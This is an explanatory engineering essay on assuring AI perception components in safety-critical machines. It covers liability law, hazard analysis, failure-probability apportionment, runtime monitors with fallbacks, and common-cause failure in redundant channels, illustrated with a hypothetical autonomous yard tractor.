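National laws will differ in places. For example, Germany and the Netherlands will keep the development risk defence, but Finland does not plan to offer it. The defence protects a manufacturer if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A manufacturer would struggle to use it for a detector that misses people in hoods, because testing the detector on people in hoods could have revealed the problem.

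### Benavides v. Tesla

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 25. Courts generally decide product liability under state law after an accident, and a jury may divide the fault. The Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes a prominent example. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

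In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and placed most of the fault on the driver. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, about 4.7 times that share, for a total of about $243 million.

Florida generally makes each defendant pay compensatory damages in proportion to its own fault. Under the EU Directive, by contrast, a driver's contribution to an accident does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective car owes an injured bystander. But the Directive provides only for compensation, so it has no equivalent of the $200 million in punitive damages.

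In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. It argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the car was defective and that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

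The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut punitive damages to three times the compensatory amount. The appeal was still pending in autumn 2026, so both the verdict and the damages could change.

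As in Tempe, the driver was not watching the road, but this time a court held Tesla partly liable. Tesla had developed Autopilot and built it into the car, so the verdict offers little guidance on how a jury would divide fault between a separate supplier and integrator.

### An illustration: the retuned threshold

Suppose the yard tractor's detector scores each possible person from 0 to 1, and the tractor brakes when a score reaches a set threshold. The supplier tested the detector at a threshold of 0.5. During trials the tractor keeps stopping for shadows, so the integrator raises the threshold to 0.7 before selling it. Months later, a worker crouches beside a trailer and the detector gives a score of 0.6. The tractor would have braked at the supplier's threshold, but at the integrator's it doesn't, and it injures the worker.

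The table shows what each set of rules would require of the three parties. Article 25 does not apply directly to the tractor, so the second row shows what would apply if the same change were made to a similar detector in a medical device after the high-risk duties begin to apply.

| Rules | Supplier | Integrator | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery law | Give the help promised in the contract | Ensure the whole tractor is safe at 0.7; meet the added AI requirements once they apply | Meet national workplace-safety duties |
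| AI Act, for a medical device | Make a written agreement and provide the necessary information and access | Meet all the provider's duties, with or without retuning | Use the device as instructed |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensate the worker if the detector itself was defective | Compensate the worker if the tractor was defective, regardless of fault | No manufacturer's liability, but possible liability for its own fault under national law |
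| Florida law | Pay for its share of fault, if any | Pay for its share, and possibly punitive damages | Pay for its share, unless workers' compensation law protects it |

The integrator is the most exposed to liability, because it raised the threshold and sold the tractor. The supplier's liability depends largely on what it told the integrator. If it gave miss rates only at a threshold of 0.5 and warned against other settings, it can argue that the defect came from the tractor's design, which is a defence for component makers under the Directive. If it advertised an adjustable threshold and didn't mention that higher settings miss more people, the worker has a better argument that the detector was defective too. The purchase contract may then determine how the two companies split the compensation, but the worker can still claim the full amount from the integrator.

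The result could be different if the operator's site manager had raised the threshold after delivery. If that counted as a substantial modification, the operator could take on a manufacturer's liability for the change, and in the medical example the operator could become the provider. The integrator could still be liable if it had let anyone in the yard change a safety-critical setting, because the worker could argue that the tractor was defective before the site manager changed the threshold.

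## From system hazards to requirements on the AI component

In the retuned-threshold example, nobody could judge whether a setting of 0.7 was acceptable because nobody had worked out how often the detector may miss a person before the whole tractor becomes too dangerous. Engineers find that limit by starting from the machine's hazards and working down to the component. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, warns against the temptation to work in reverse and write requirements to fit the data a team already has.

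### The operating domain

The analysis starts with the operating domain, because a hazard in one yard may not exist in another. For the tractor, the integrator might state a top speed, the slopes and surfaces, the dimmest light, the heaviest rain and the kinds of people who may be present. A person or a sensor should be able to check each entry, so a light level at ground height, which a light meter can measure, is a better entry than "good visibility".

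The IET guide distinguishes four sets of inputs: those the software can accept, those engineers expect in normal operation, those that arrive when another part of the system has failed, and those an attacker has prepared. A list of weather conditions covers only normal operation. A camera with a cracked lens or a frozen picture still sends images, and the detector will produce an output for them too.

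The integrator also has to estimate how often each condition occurs. A model that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same image, so its errors are not random in the way that a worn relay's are. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper on aircraft systems, explains why such a model can still have a failure probability. The randomness is in which inputs arrive:

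P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all inputs x. P(x) is the probability of meeting x in use, and w(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Moving the detector from a dry yard to a wet one changes P(x) and therefore the failure probability.

### Finding the hazards

The yard tractor could hit a person, lose its trailer, or brake so hard that the load shifts. The detector can contribute to hitting a person by missing someone, and to hard braking by reporting someone who isn't there. It doesn't affect whether the tractor loses its trailer. A higher detection threshold makes hitting a person more likely and hard braking less likely, so an engineer who considers only one of these hazards will choose the wrong setting.

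Many hazard analyses look for failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), for example, engineers list the ways a component can fail and trace each one to its effect on the system. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) applies this method to a pedestrian detector. In one entry, the detector misses a pedestrian because it has not generalised well, and it has not generalised well because the specification behind its training was incomplete. The remedies listed are a balanced training set in design and a comparison with data from another sensor in operation.

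In a fault tree, engineers begin with the harmful event and work down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If any one failure is enough, they add the failure probabilities, which is accurate enough when these are small. If two failures must coincide, they multiply the probabilities, provided the failures are independent. Fault trees are attractive mainly because this arithmetic lets engineers divide a target probability for the harmful event among components.

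A fault tree can easily leave out a trained component's typical error. Pai found this omission in an analysis, published in 2024, of a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The fault tree equated a missing warning with a loss of the warning function. But the neural network can fail to recognise the sign while the camera, computer and alarm are all working.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers first name the losses and hazards. They then draw who or what sends commands to each part, and what feedback comes back. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe:

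- it is absent when the system needs it
- it is present when it causes harm
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or lasts too long

Finally, they look for scenarios that would lead to each unsafe command.

Suppose a worker walks in front of the tractor and it stops. The worker then crouches below the camera's field of view to pick up a glove. The detector correctly reports that the image contains no person, the controller releases the brake, and the tractor starts moving. The brake command stopped too soon, although every part met its specification. A fault tree with an entry for "detector misses a person" would probably not include this case, because the detector didn't miss anyone in the image. The controller should be required to keep the tractor still until another sensor or a human confirms that the path is clear.

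STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so engineers can't use it to tell the supplier how many misses are tolerable. They can use a fault tree for that, but it covers only the events that somebody thought to include. For a machine like the tractor, it seems sensible to look for scenarios with STPA first and then use a fault tree to divide the target among those that engineers can quantify.

### Harm without any fault

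ISO 21448 provides the car industry with terms for accidents in which nothing breaks. A functional insufficiency is a limitation in what the system can do, and a triggering condition is a situation that exposes it. In the Tempe crash, one insufficiency was that the software tended to discard a person's earlier positions, and one triggering condition was a woman pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crossing. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

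Burton explains that ISO 21448 requires a quantitative acceptance criterion and validation targets for each safety goal. Validation targets are the values that test results must reach to support the claim that the system meets the criterion. The team can then refine the criteria and targets and allocate them to subsystems such as perception. For the tractor, the acceptance criterion is the limit of one collision per million hours, and one validation target might be a detection rate on wet evenings.

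The standard works alongside ISO 26262. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), engineers using ISO 26262 assess each hazard, set a safety goal to address it and give the goal an integrity level. Every requirement they derive from that goal inherits the level. A third document, ISO/PAS 8800, adds a step in which engineers allocate safety requirements to the AI system itself, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists several sources for these requirements, including the definition of the input space, the safety analyses and any insufficiencies found in operation. Because some insufficiencies may be found only in operation, the requirements can't be final when the vehicle goes on sale.

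### Grading the use of AI

An AI component that can trigger the brakes needs stronger evidence than one that only advises a person. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, grades this difference on two scales. The usage level describes how the AI affects a safety function, and the technology class describes how far engineers can assure the AI with existing methods. The report also observes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it.

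Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, summarise six usage levels and three technology classes for AI. At level A1, the AI is part of a safety system and makes automated decisions. At level D, it is outside the safety function and can't affect it, because the design segregates it and controls its behaviour. The levels in between include AI that engineers use only during development, and AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. Existing techniques are sufficient to develop and review class I technology, only partly sufficient for class II and not sufficient for class III.

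Their own system is an example of level D. It forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel, so that the crew can act early. A separate conventional controller shuts everything down when the gas reaches a flammable concentration, and a wrong forecast does not disable it. The grade depends on this segregation, but the forecast and the shutdown use the same sensor readings, and a crew that trusts a reassuring forecast may be slower to act. The IET guide notes that an AI component can also affect a conventional safety system indirectly, by making it respond to more emergencies and so giving it more chances to fail.

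The tractor's detector triggers the brakes by itself, so it belongs at A1, and a deep neural network would hardly qualify as class I. The integrator could move it to a lower-risk level by making another safeguard good enough to meet the whole target alone. The camera would then only make the driving smoother. This would mean spending more on sensors or driving more slowly, but the integrator would need much less evidence about the neural network.

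TR 5469 is guidance, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements in its first part and guidance and examples in two further parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, says that companies should use the first part together with existing functional safety standards. In 2024 the IET expected publication in 2026. ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of the examples on 11 April 2026. In October Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft under development, so suppliers can currently claim conformity only with a draft.

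### From collisions per hour to misses per encounter

In the yard tractor illustration, there are 0.01 encounters per operating hour and the limit is one collision per million hours. If every missed person is hit, the permitted miss probability p follows from a single division:

0.01 × p ≤ 0.000001, so p ≤ 0.0001

The tractor may therefore miss one person in 10,000 encounters. The integrator shouldn't count on people jumping clear.

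The permitted probability depends on the encounter rate as much as on the target. If workers come to trust the tractor and step in front of it five times as often, the permitted probability falls to 1 in 50,000, even though the detector has not changed. The operator could also halve the encounters by fencing off the walkways, which would double the permitted probability to 1 in 5,000. The integrator should therefore write the encounter rate into the requirements as an assumption, and someone in the yard should count encounters to check it.

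A detector that misses only 1 person in 10,000 would be hard to build and harder to prove. The integrator adds a separate lidar stop, which brakes for any object above a set size within stopping distance. The tractor now misses a person only if both safeguards fail. The integrator allows each of them to miss 1 person in 100:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

This multiplication is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently, and fog or heavy rain could easily make both fail together. Other splits would give the same product, such as 1 in 10 for the camera and 1 in 1,000 for the lidar. The split should depend on what each supplier can realistically demonstrate.

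### Why accuracy per frame is not enough

The supplier may offer a detector that finds people in 99 percent of frames, but that is different from the percentage of encounters in which it finds the person. Suppose testers record 100 encounters with each of three detectors, and the tractor brakes if the detector finds the person in at least one frame.

| Detector | Frames showing a person | Frames missed | Accuracy per frame | People missed |
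|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 in each encounter | One in each of 20 encounters | 99.0% | 0 in 100 |
| B | 20 in each encounter | All 20 in one encounter | 99.0% | 1 in 100 |
| C | 200 in each of 95 encounters, 20 in each of 5 | All frames in the 5 short encounters | 99.5% | 5 in 100 |

Detector C has the highest accuracy per frame but misses the most people, because people who stay in view for a long time account for most of the frames, while a person who steps out from behind a trailer appears in only a few. Accuracy per frame is even less informative if the supplier also counts frames without people. An encounter lasts 20 frames, or two seconds at ten frames a second, and happens once in 100 hours, so a detector that never reported anyone would be right in more than 99.999 percent of frames.

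Pai's taxiing example shows how to derive a per-image figure properly. A malfunction of the warning counts as minor, because pilots should see the signs anyway, so the target is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The fault tree allots 4 in 10,000 per flight to missed signs. With an average of two signs per flight, that leaves 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation. As the aircraft approaches a sign, the system examines 12 images and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The sign therefore goes unconfirmed if the network misses it in seven or more. If p is the miss probability per image and the misses are independent, the probability of this is

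P(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1. A network that misses a sign in one image out of ten is therefore good enough, on paper, for a system that may miss one sign in 5,000.

But consecutive images of the same sign are nearly identical, so a network that misses the sign in the first image will often miss it in the rest. In the worst case, it misses all 12 images of one sign in ten and detects the others perfectly. Such a network would meet the limit of 0.1 per image but miss signs 500 times as often as the target allows. Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent, and argues that the formula is acceptable for setting requirements but not for verifying them. That is reasonable only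 if the limit for each taxi operation remains a separate requirement, as it does in Pai's list, and the testers check it on real sequences. The per-image limit is a useful design goal for the people who train the network, but the integrator should use the miss rate per encounter to decide whether to accept the component.

### Assumptions, guarantees and the meaning of "person"

Burton expresses a requirement on a trained component as a contract, a form that Burton and several co-authors developed in earlier papers:

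for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A is a set of assumptions about the operating domain and the rest of the system, M(i) is the component's output for input i, and G is the set of guarantees that the output must satisfy whenever the assumptions hold. Nobody can prove that the guarantees hold for every image, so Burton requires only that they hold with a probability that meets the acceptance criterion. That probability is the share of inputs satisfying A whose outputs satisfy G, weighted by how often each input occurs in use. Burton concedes that engineers never know those weights exactly in a setting as complex as road traffic, so any failure rate they measure is an approximation.

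Besides limiting the average error rate, a guarantee can limit consecutive errors, require similar error rates for different classes of input, or specify how much sensor noise the component must tolerate. For the tractor's detector, the central guarantee might be that in at least 99 of 100 encounters, it reports a person in time for the tractor to stop. The integrator should add a separate limit for each listed condition.

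Each assumption needs an owner, because the supplier's guarantee lapses when the assumption is false. The yard tractor's contract might include these:

| Assumption | Who makes it true | How they would notice a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| The yard is at least as bright as the stated limit | Operator | Light meter on the tractor |
| The lens is clean and the image is live | Integrator | Automatic image check |
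| The tractor keeps below the stated speed | Integrator | Wheel-speed sensor |
| The camera has the height and angle used in testing | Integrator | Calibration check at start-up |

The guarantee is harder to write because it contains the word "person". Burton points out that even "detect a pedestrian in the road" doesn't specify which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance the component must detect one, how much of the body may be hidden, or how many consecutive errors the system can tolerate. Engineers can specify the last three with numbers, but they can only keep adding cases to describe what counts as a pedestrian.

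Conventional requirements can have the same flaw. The IET guide gives the example "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light", which is wrong when the signal is broken or a police officer waves the traffic through. With ordinary software, an engineer can trace the unexpected behaviour to the faulty requirement, but may not be able to do so with a trained component.

A second reason for the lidar stop, apart from the arithmetic, is that its requirement specifies only the size and distance of an object, so it needs no definition of a person. The lidar stop will also brake for cardboard boxes, and the integrator has to decide how much of this braking the operator will tolerate.

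### A change that bypassed the hazard analysis

The apportionment is valid only for the design that the engineers analysed. The IET guide, following IEC 61508, calls for an impact analysis whenever someone modifies a safety-related system. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of an inadequate analysis. Its MCAS subsystem, which Boeing had defended by citing its record in a tanker aircraft, pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS was conventional flight-control software and used no machine learning.

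Boeing first designed the 737 MAX version of its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) for rare high-speed manoeuvres. MCAS acted only when the wing's angle to the airflow and the g-force were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. After these changes, one faulty angle sensor was enough to trigger MCAS, and it could activate repeatedly.

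Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and kept that rating. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the regulator certification documents describing the change. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of an unintended activation had left out the sensor fault that could cause it, so the test pilots never faced the other alarms the fault would set off. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

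A similar change of authority could happen on the yard tractor. Suppose the operator complains about stops for cardboard boxes, and the integrator lets the camera override the lidar whenever the detector finds no person. The change might take only a few lines of code, but a miss by the camera would then be enough to cause a collision. The tractor would miss at least 1 person in 100, a hundred times the permitted rate, even though both components still met their own requirements.

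## Designing the system so that it tolerates the component's failures

Letting the camera overrule the lidar stop was dangerous because it gave the final decision to the part of the tractor that engineers can predict least. A tolerant design lets the trained component do the everyday work but gives the final decision to simpler parts, which limit the damage when that component is wrong.

### The case for trusting the component very little

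*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes three ways to make a system dependable. Engineers can keep faults out of each component, design the system so that a fault in one part doesn't make the whole fail, or arrange for failures to do little harm. Critical software has traditionally depended on the first approach, which requires a nearly complete understanding of the software. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, and testing alone can't make up for this when failures must be very rare. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely mainly on the second approach, using simpler parts to check the AI component while it runs.

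The model for this design is the nuclear power station. A control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant drifts towards danger, a limitation system brings it back to safe operation without stopping it. If that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee that the plant meets its safety target. The other two reduce the need for shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

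In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) urge engineers to pursue "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They welcome better models, but a model that fails less often still lacks a justified limit on its failure rate.

The argument is strongest when a simple part can meet the whole target alone. On the yard tractor, neither safeguard can meet it alone. The camera and the lidar stop may each miss 1 person in 100, so the integrator still depends partly on the neural network and needs evidence about it.

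### Limits on outputs

The simplest protection is to limit the component's commands to fixed bounds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that receives the desired command and sends the closest command that keeps the system safe. The paper distinguishes a state that breaks no rule now from one in which the system can keep obeying the rules. For example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time.

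A useful limit for the tractor therefore has to account for stopping distance:

v · t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, a the deceleration and d the distance to the nearest thing the tractor might hit.

Some limits can be checked without a camera. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, which an ordinary navigation system can check. Checking such limits catches commands that are dangerous whatever is in front of the machine, but not commands that seem reasonable because the system has misperceived its surroundings, such as driving at a permitted speed towards a person the detector has missed.

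The integrator needs evidence that the output limits are right for every load, slope and surface in the operating domain, and that no other command can bypass them. A badly chosen limit can also cause harm. In Tempe, one such limit suppressed hard braking for one second.

### A monitor with a simple fallback

The Simplex architecture replaces the component's commands when they become dangerous. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first proposed it to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes its purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority without trying to verify the controller.

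Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which the untrusted controller was a person. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft told him three times by radio to recover. A system called Auto GCAS predicted a collision with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up.

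The standards body ASTM turned the pattern into requirements for unmanned aircraft in F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The designer sets an outer bound that the system must never cross and a trigger threshold inside it. The gap between them has to allow for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The designer also works out the coverage:

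coverage = (conditions in which a monitor works) ∩ (conditions in which a fallback works)

The tractor's brakes couldn't stop it in time on an icy ramp, even if the monitor detected the danger, and in thick fog the monitor might detect nothing, even though the brakes would work. ASTM allows the system to operate only within the coverage, which excludes both conditions. A monitor also misses any kind of danger it wasn't designed to detect.

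The monitor, the switch and the fallback need strong evidence of their own, because the trained component no longer provides it. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, explain that under standards such as ISO 26262, a sufficiently independent monitor takes on the integrity level, and engineers can treat the trained component as not safety-related. They must first analyse and remove common-cause failures and failures that could spread from one part to the other. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, relax the requirement to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe, by allowing checks during operation instead.

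ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent the system from switching rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. If false alarms stop a tractor every few minutes, its operator will soon ask someone to make the monitor less sensitive.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when the main controller changes, which would be convenient when a supplier keeps retraining the component. But verifying the safety mechanism is enough only if it meets the target on its own. If an update makes the tractor's camera miss 2 people in 100 instead of 1, the collision rate doubles, although the lidar stop hasn't changed. Hobbs and colleagues and ASTM both warn against using the pattern to compensate for a poor main component.

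### When the function has no simple check

The main objection to this approach is that some functions have no simple independent check. A monitor can compare the tractor's planned path with the detector's list of people, but this doesn't protect anyone the detector has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby raise this problem themselves. A safety check on actions depends on a picture of the surroundings, and for a self-driving car that picture is hard to build without AI.

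A guard may be able to manage with a much cruder picture. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a lidar algorithm that doesn't classify objects and only checks whether something is there. Its geometry guarantees that it detects an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The guarantee therefore extends to a distance of (y − b)/k, and the vehicle has to be able to stop within it. A crouching worker has a smaller y than a standing one, so a tractor with this guard would have to drive more slowly to protect people who crouch.

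In a simulator, Bansal and colleagues made an AI driving model miss a parked obstacle by replaying its commands from an empty road. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the guard, but always stopped with it. However, the guard was so cautious that the car completed only one run in ten when the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger. When the researchers let the guard use the AI model's own lane estimates to ignore obstacles outside the car's lane, the car completed seven runs in ten.

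These results support the principle, but they don't carry over to a freight yard. The runs were few and took place in clear daylight, and the guarantee assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. The researchers describe people or vehicles crossing the path as an open problem.

The use of lane estimates is also somewhat questionable. The researchers treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither output feeds into the other. But both come from the same trained model and the same sensors, so poor conditions could spoil both at once. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover this case, and their own analysis shows that the guard with lane estimates is then at least as risky as the guard without them.

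Bloomfield and Rushby's first reply to the objection is that an emergency guard doesn't need to understand every way a dangerous situation can develop, because at the last second it can do little except brake or swerve. They acknowledge that such a guard will be crude, and cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

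Second, they would put another AI-based layer, with its own perception, between the main system and the emergency guard. Nobody could give strong assurance for this layer, but it would only need to make emergency stops rare. In their example, the main system recognises a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, which would make the emergency guard brake hard. To avoid this, the middle layer detects an unidentified obstacle early and changes lanes.

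Third, engineers can change the task. They can use different guards for different conditions, such as traffic jams and motorways, or give a driverless shuttle bus its own track so that it doesn't need sophisticated perception.

This reply is convincing for machines that can safely stop, as the yard tractor usually can. A self-driving taxi sometimes can't stop safely, and Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents in San Francisco in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback system must be able to keep flying it.

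### Redundant channels and common-cause failure

Redundant channels do the same job in different ways. Knight and Leveson mention two early uses in conventional software. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signals and turned the lights red when their outputs differed. Both designs detect an error unless both programs make it.

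On the tractor, either channel can apply the brakes. If one channel misses a hazard, the other can still stop the tractor, but needless stops are more frequent because a false alarm from either one also applies the brakes.

The integrator has assumed that the channels fail independently. In fact, the joint miss probability is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar fails, given that the camera misses)

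If the lidar stop fails in 10 percent of the encounters the camera misses, rather than 1 percent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of encounters, or 1 in 1,000. At 0.01 encounters per hour, that is ten collisions per million operating hours, ten times the target.

The component tests might not reveal the problem. The following table shows 10,000 encounters in which each channel misses exactly 1 person in 100:

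| | Lidar stop works | Lidar stop fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detects the person | 9,810 | 90 | 9,900 |
| Camera misses the person | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

The tractor misses ten people when the target allows one, even though both suppliers have met their requirement and both test reports are correct. Only a test that records both channels in the same encounters can show this shortfall.

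This can happen even if the channels share no parts. Suppose one encounter in ten takes place in heavy rain or fog, when each channel misses one person in ten, and neither channel misses anyone in better weather. Even if the two channels fail independently in bad weather, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all the people they encounter. Each channel's overall miss rate is still 1 in 100, so the tenfold increase comes from the weather alone.

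Morikawa and Matsubara recommend at least three differently designed components when engineers rely on redundancy for a trained function. The components can differ in the kind of input they use, or in their models, training data and development teams. For the tractor, different inputs seem more valuable. A second camera-based detector from another supplier would still have trouble in the dark, whereas a lidar provides its own light. Rain and fog can affect both types of sensor, so the integrator should test them together in those conditions first.

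### Evidence that separate designs share errors

The best-known test of the independence assumption comes from conventional software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from a single specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests.

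The researchers then ran every version on the same million inputs and checked the results against those of a carefully tested reference program. The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on some inputs, as many as eight failed together. One reason may be that the students found the same parts of the problem hardest, since their questionnaire answers about this were surprisingly similar.

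Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on software engineering research, reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote programs in three languages from the original specification. The post compares how often at least two programs failed on the same input with how often this would have happened if their failures had been independent:

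| Programs | Expected shared failures | Actual shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

Shared failures occurred at about ten times the expected rate among the students' programs and 7 to 71 times the expected rate among the AI-written ones. The AI-written programs appeared to fail less often overall, but using several vendors and languages didn't make their errors independent.

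All the programs in both experiments followed the same specification, which may have caused some of the shared mistakes. Supporters of redundant programming criticised the original experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. The experiments tested programs, not perception models, so an integrator can't apply these ratios to a camera and a lidar. But inputs that are hard for one design are often hard for another, and this probably applies to perception too. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about a Cruise self-driving taxi when they ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels.

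An integrator also can't prove independence by running more tests if the required failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli reach this conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and they find the other arguments for independence too weak to replace experiments. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but add that tests can support modest confidence in independence and can reveal signs that it is absent. The 1 in 100 failure rate for the lidar stop, given a camera miss, therefore needs its own evidence. Without it, the integrator should assume a higher rate and look for the remaining risk reduction elsewhere in the system.

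### Checks on the inputs

Another safeguard is to recognise when the component is receiving data it can't handle. ASTM's standard describes two conventional checks. One rejects invalid data, such as a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees. The other compares independent measurements with each other and with known behaviour. For instance, if the wheels are turning but the camera image never changes, the image has probably frozen.

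These checks catch broken sensors and corrupted signals, but not a clear, live image of something absent from the training data. For that, engineers can use a detector of unfamiliar inputs, which measures how different an image is from the training examples, or a model that estimates its own uncertainty. Bansal and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but offer no firm guarantee. A model can also be wrong about an image that looks ordinary, such as one of a person crouching beside a wheel in good light.

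If engineers know which condition causes the failures, measuring it directly is often better. In the weather example above, all the joint misses happen in heavy rain or fog. If a visibility sensor detects these conditions before nine out of ten of the encounters that occur in them, and the tractor then stays parked, the joint miss probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which meets the target. However, the tractor stands idle about 9 percent of the time, assuming that encounters are equally frequent in all weather.

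The integrator needs evidence of how many of the component's actual errors an input check catches, as well as how many unusual images it flags. If the component fails to detect crouching workers, a check that flags every wet lens but none of those workers may do little for safety. The integrator also needs the false alarm rate and results from tests on kinds of unfamiliar input that the check's designers didn't use.

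### A human supervisor

ASTM's standard allows a human to act as the fallback. A person can recognise situations that nobody planned for and judge whether an unfamiliar object matters. But like a machine, the person must be available when the monitor selects them, and the designer must account for all the time they take to act. The F-16 instructor saw the danger and reacted several times, but he could respond only by radio.

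Suppose the integrator wants a control-room supervisor to make up for the common-cause failures by watching the tractor's camera image. The tractor now misses 1 person in 1,000, so the supervisor would have to prevent nine out of ten of the resulting collisions.

The integrator shouldn't count on the supervisor at all. An encounter lasts two seconds, and in that time the supervisor has to notice the person, decide to act and press the button, and the tractor has to stop. At one encounter per 100 hours, both channels fail together once in 100,000 hours, so a supervisor who watches one tractor for 2,000 hours a year would be needed about once in 50 years. People don't stay ready for something that will probably never happen in their working life, and the safety driver in Tempe lost attention on a far busier task. Many of the failures would also occur in rain or fog, when the supervisor's picture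 is poor too.

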